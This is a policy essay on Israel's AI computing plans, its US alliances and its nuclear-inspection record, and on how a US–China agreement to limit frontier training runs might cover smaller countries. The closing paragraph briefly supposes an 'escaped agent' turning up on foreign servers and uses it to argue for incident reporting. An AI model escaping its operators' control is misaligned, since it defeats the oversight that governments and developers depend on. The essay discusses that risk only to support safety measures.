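Wrobel's *Israel must build own AI infrastructure or risk dependence on foreign tech* quotes Michael Kagan, Nvidia's chief technology officer, as telling a conference at Tel Aviv University in November that Israel is "one of the three countries at the frontier of AI". Kagan is not a neutral source, since he co-founded Mellanox. He based the claim on chip design and on companies that work on AI safety and applications, and he named no Israeli model. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns* describes Israel as strong in cybersecurity but behind in AI more broadly and trying to catch up. Both descriptions can be right, because a country can be good at designing chips without training a leading model.

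Israel used to be closer to the frontier. In 2021 the Tel Aviv company AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1, a language model with 178 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3. American companies then spent far more than AI21 could, and it struggled to gain market share, according to VC Cafe's *Israel’s 2026 National AI Strategy*.

Israelis now contribute to frontier AI mostly through foreign companies. Annapurna Labs, an Israeli firm that Amazon bought in 2015, develops AI chips on which Anthropic trains its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta have research centres in Israel. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded to build only superintelligence, has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. If US restrictions on American companies covered their foreign offices, they would also restrain much of the frontier work that Israelis do.

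In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that an army system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its tools only help analysts. Whichever account is right, software that ranks people in a database needs a tiny fraction of the compute of a frontier model. Israel could therefore accept a limit on large training runs without giving up any such system, though it would probably resist a broad promise about human control of military decisions.

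### The national plans

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced a National AI Directorate in October 2025 and chose Erez Askal, a former head of a military intelligence unit, to lead it. In May 2026 the cabinet approved a first work plan to give universities and the public sector access to 5,000 advanced accelerators a year from 2027 to 2032, according to JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators*. This could mean adding 5,000 accelerators each year, for a total of 30,000 by 2032, or providing the same 5,000 throughout.

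In August, Israel's National AI Directorate (2026) announced a five-year plan that starts with 5,000 accelerators and aims for at least 100,000. It expects the private market to lead this expansion. The directorate wants Israel to be the first country to use AI throughout public life, and does not expect Israel's advantage to come from building the largest models. The Israel Innovation Authority's *AI Strategy 2026* (2026) likewise aimed for leadership in fields "where excellence outweighs scale".

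The August plan also includes new laboratories for defending AI systems against attack. These could be Israel's most useful contribution to an international agreement, since developers everywhere need better containment and better protection for their weights.

Askal wanted much more by November. He set a target of about 300,000 accelerators, a third of them for universities, government, defence and start-ups and the rest for technology companies and data centres. He also wants a national model. Wrobel reported that the strategy would cost an estimated $2–5 billion a year and that nobody has committed any of the money. The directorate started with 120 million shekels, mostly for 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented* called the August plan "extremely modest" and found no itemised budget. Jacob Nagel, a former general, had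 earlier proposed spending 18 billion shekels on 60,000 chips within two years.

Israel has even less computing power today. Its national supercomputer programme will share out 1,000 Nvidia B200 accelerators among companies and researchers over several years, according to The Jerusalem Post. Each is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so all 1,000 together would take about three and a half years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

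### How many chips make a country matter

The same run would take one H100 about 2.9 million days. The table applies this figure to the Israeli plans and to announced projects in three other countries.

| Project | Size | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, first stage | 5,000 chips | 19 months |
| United Kingdom, Isambard-AI in Bristol | 5,448 chips | 17 months |
| France, Mistral's first large site | 18,000 newer chips | 2 months |
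| Israel, August goal | 100,000 chips | 29 days |
| United Arab Emirates, first stage of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | 3 weeks |
| Israel, November target | 300,000 chips | 10 days |

The French row is based on chips two and a half times as fast as an H100, and the Emirati row on H100s drawing 1.4 kilowatts each. Newer chips would shorten the other times too. If they were four times as fast, Israel's first 5,000 would finish in under five months and 100,000 in a week.

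Israel is therefore not about to become a frontier developer. A model that took 19 months to train would be out of date before training ended. An Israeli company could train a very large model with 100,000 chips, but only if it had most of them in one place, and the government intends to spread them among many users. Even with 100,000 chips, Israel would have about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, and less than a tenth of the number in China.

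Smaller developers could catch up during a long agreement, because the frontier would stand still while training methods kept improving. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, then after one year Israel's first 5,000 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in about six months, and after two years they could do it in about two months. Those chips would draw roughly 7 megawatts, too little for satellites to find them reliably.

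Whether Israel must take part depends as much on the level of the limit as on its duration. Israel's first 5,000 chips could exceed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days, and its 1,000 B200s could do so in about two weeks. The United States and China could leave Israel out of a one-year slowdown that applied above 10²⁶ FLOP, but a halt that lasted decades at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to include Israel and dozens of other countries.

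The Emirates has already shown how a small country can reach that level. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B, an open-weight model, on up to 4,096 chips rented in Amazon's cloud. Judging by the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, the run took nearly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost four times the draft treaty's ceiling. A register of only the chips located in the Emirates would have missed it. Inspectors would also need to know who was renting chips elsewhere. American suppliers now have to find this out for Chinese customers but not for most others.

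Britain has Google DeepMind's headquarters and a government institute that tests frontier models, so it could contribute staff and methods that the United States and China lack. France has Mistral, by most accounts the strongest developer outside those two countries. Epoch AI estimated that one of Mistral's 2024 models took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is above the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, so EU law already gives Mistral safety duties that no Israeli or Emirati developer has at home.

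### Israel's alliances

Israel has tied its AI plans closely to the United States. It was among the first members of Pax Silica, and in January 2026 it became the first country to sign a joint AI declaration with Washington under that initiative, according to Report's *Israel becomes first country to sign joint AI declaration with US* (2026). The two governments agreed to work together on AI, energy, space and semiconductors. Askal said the governments would set up joint laboratories for applied AI in Israel, Steidler reported in *Israel and America Up Their AI Collaboration*.

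Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, said at the signing that "shared supply chains are actually more powerful than shared ideology" (Azriel, 2026, *Washington and Jerusalem sign landmark AI and critical technologies pact*). In remarks that the Hudson Institute published, he presented Pax Silica as part of a strategy to win the AI race.

The San Francisco Declaration, which Israel signed on 15 November, fits that purpose. Tulsa Today printed the text in *Secure Foundations* (2026). The ten signatories plan five working groups but do not mention loss of control or the pace of development. The planned group on "SI security and resilience" could take up containment or incident reporting if its members wanted to. A footnote explains that for some participants "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence, so not all of America's partners have adopted Trump's term.

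*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a response in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle". Chinese officials would probably count chips in Israel or the Emirates as part of the American total. If the United States agreed to slow down at home while its companies kept training models at an Emirati site, Beijing would see that as cheating, even if the agreement allowed it. China may therefore have a stronger interest than the United States in including smaller developers.

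Israel would find it hard to stay out if Washington asked it to join, because its developers depend on American chips and the United States already decides which foreign companies may buy them. Israel is also a member of Pax Silica, but it has not promised as a member to accept limits on AI development. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes that critics call the group non-binding and unfocused. An American president who wanted Israel to accept a limit would therefore have to use chip licences or direct pressure.

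Askal worries about this dependence. Wrobel wrote that the American order that led Anthropic to restrict its strongest models in June sharpened Israeli concerns about losing access. "If it's not your AI, you have no control over your country," Askal said in November. He fears losing control to foreign companies and governments, while the people calling for a slowdown fear losing it to machines. A deal between Washington and Beijing that capped Israeli development and promised nothing in return would confirm his fear. A guarantee that Israel could keep using the best existing models would address it and require little of either power.

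He does not want to build everything alone, though. After the San Francisco signing he spoke of "Collaborative Sovereignty", according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). An agreement that gave Israel some say over the rules would fit that phrase better than one that the two powers dictated.

### What Israel has signed

Israel signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the ministers' statement in Seoul, while China signed only the first. Israel was not a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, and it is not listed among the countries that signed the Paris statement.

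In September 2024 Israel was one of the first countries to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI. This is the closest it has come to a binding commitment, but the convention binds only countries that ratify it, and its national security exemption would exclude the army's systems even then.

Israel has been more reluctant on military AI. At a conference in The Hague in February 2023, more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI. Israel attended but did not endorse it. In December that year the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to have the secretary-general study autonomous weapons. Israel, China and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and the United States voted in favour.

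No Israeli minister or senior official seems to have said publicly whether Israel would join a slowdown. The government's other statements suggest little enthusiasm. Netanyahu said in August that he wanted Israel to be a "global superpower" in AI and that those who could not keep up would be "left behind" (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). i24NEWS's *Military use, cyberattacks and political messaging* (2026) described Israel's approach as light regulation and heavy investment. But nobody has had to ask Israel for a formal position yet, and a small ally might wait for Washington to announce its position first.

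### What Israel's nuclear policy suggests about inspectors

Israel has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and has never confirmed or denied having nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Israel has about 90 warheads.

Under American pressure in the 1960s, Israel let American scientists visit its reactor near Dimona about once a year. Israel kept the visits short and hid its underground plant for separating plutonium, which the scientists never found. After President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding in 1969, the United States ended the visits and stopped pressing Israel to sign the NPT, and Israel kept quiet about its weapons. In 1986 a Dimona technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

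An AI negotiator could reasonably conclude from Israel's history that it would not let foreigners into its most sensitive sites, might deceive them if it had to, and would punish anyone who revealed its secrets, though much of that history does not apply to AI.

- The NPT recognises only countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, so Israel would have had to disarm in order to join. An AI agreement could let it keep every model it has and accept the same limits as everyone else.
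- Israel benefits when its enemies are unsure about its nuclear weapons, but it gains nothing from hiding most of its AI. It publishes its chip targets because it wants investors, customers and foreign laboratories.
- Israel built the Dimona reactor with French help before suppliers had agreed on strict controls, and has run it for decades. AI accelerators go out of date within a few years, and whoever sells the replacements can ask for inspections each time.

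Askal wants some of Israel's domestic chips for defence, and Israel would almost certainly ask to exempt computing that belongs to its army and intelligence services. A large exemption would leave inspections elsewhere with little value. If a third of 100,000 chips were exempt, the exempt chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months without inspection. The United States and China would want the same exemption for far more chips, so negotiators would have to solve this problem whether or not Israel took part.

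Israel's record on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty suggests a possible compromise. Israel signed the treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, and its officials have raised concerns about abuse of on-site inspections, Israel's standing on the treaty's executive body and whether its neighbours would comply. It still hosts two seismic stations that send data to the treaty's monitoring network. Similarly, power meters on a military data centre could show that the site was too small for a forbidden AI training run, or was not being used for training at all, without anyone going inside.

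The Emirates took a different course on nuclear energy. It had no weapons programme to protect and badly wanted foreign technology. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and it accepted strict international inspections in return for American nuclear technology. G42's agreement to let American officials see who uses its chips follows the same pattern. Israel's position on AI chips is now closer to the Emirates' position in 2009 than to its own in the 1960s.

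### Projects that leave stricter countries

A country with no frontier developer could still gain one if strict rules elsewhere drove a company out. Israel is already trying to attract leading AI laboratories, and the Emirates can offer them electricity, money and chips.

Bitcoin mining is a useful precedent because it also depends on large numbers of specialised chips. China cracked down on it in the spring of 2021, which moved the activity more than it reduced it. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the American share of bitcoin's computing power rose from about 17% in April to 35% in August, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8% to 18%. By early 2022, the centre's data showed about a fifth of the total back in China, much of it apparently running covertly.

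An AI company would find it harder to move than a cryptocurrency miner would. Mining machines can run in a warehouse with a poor internet connection, while a training cluster needs fast links between thousands of chips and far better cooling. The company might also lose its American customers, and some of its staff would refuse to go. But it would not have to ship its machines if a host already had enough of them. Its researchers and model weights could move in a few days, now that the United States has dropped its planned control on exporting weights.

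The United States could restrict the people instead. Since October 2022 it has required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. A similar rule could bar them from working on frontier training in any country outside the agreement. China reportedly already restricts foreign travel by some of its AI researchers. Such rules would not cover foreign staff, and a government that respects personal freedom should be reluctant to keep the rules in place for long.

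The most dangerous host for a relocated company would be a country that already had a large site when the agreement began. At 200 megawatts, the first stage of Stargate UAE could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks, before other governments had agreed on a response. Refusing to sell the Emirates more chips would come too late to prevent the run. Israel could offer the company an excellent workforce, but with 5,000 chips the same run would take more than a year.

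### Starting with two countries or with many

The United States and China could sign first and admit others later, as Scher and colleagues propose in their draft treaty. Two governments can negotiate faster than 50, and the more countries there are whose good faith matters, the more trust each of them needs. The two could also settle the details of inspection before asking other countries to accept them.

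An agreement between two countries can fail because of the countries it leaves out. The INF Treaty did not bind China, which built a large force of the missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union had given up, and Trump cited this in 2018 as one of his reasons for leaving. Countries that don't join at the start may also take a long time to do so. France and China joined the NPT in 1992, 22 years after it took effect, and India, Pakistan and Israel never have. AI negotiators could not wait that long if better training methods let a country with 5,000 chips match today's large models within two years.

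A wider agreement from the start would deal with this and would be harder to dismiss as a cartel of the two leaders. But it gives every participant a chance to hold up the rest. The nuclear test-ban treaty can enter into force only after 44 named countries have ratified it. Israel, the United States and China are among the 44, but none of the three has ratified it, and after 30 years the treaty is still not in force. Negotiators should not make the AI agreement wait for Israel's ratification.

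The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer suggests how to combine the two designs. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in 1987. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries ten more years to comply, and in 1990 agreed on a fund to help them pay for the change. China and India joined after that, and eventually every UN member did. But manufacturers could sell substitutes for the chemicals, while nothing would fully replace a more capable AI model for a government that wanted one. Members of an AI agreement would therefore have to offer other countries more, or threaten to withhold more from them.

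Smaller developers could carry out a forbidden run if they had enough chips, so the agreement could require a country to join once the chips on its territory, or under its developers' control elsewhere, could complete such a run within 90 days. Members would stop supplying advanced chips to any country that refused. If runs above 10²⁶ FLOP were forbidden, the threshold would start at about 32,000 H100s or their equivalent and fall each year as training methods improved. Under announced plans, the Emirates would be over the threshold from the beginning, and France would be close to it or over it. Israel would cross it while building up to 100,000 chips. Even with 5,000, it would cross within two years if training methods kept improving at the present rate.

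Cutting off American chips would work only if China also withheld its own. Otherwise a country that lost its American supply could turn to Huawei, whose accelerators are slower but adequate for a developer willing to wait. The threat of a cutoff would be more credible if the United States stopped using the same chips as leverage in trade disputes.

Some measures should include as many countries as possible from the start. Anyone with an open-weight model and a few chips could help a terrorist design a pathogen, so every country left out of a ban on using AI to make biological weapons weakens it. A channel for reporting AI incidents also becomes more useful with each new member, since an escaped agent could turn up on a server in Israel as easily as in China. Israel could join both measures now, because neither requires admitting inspectors.
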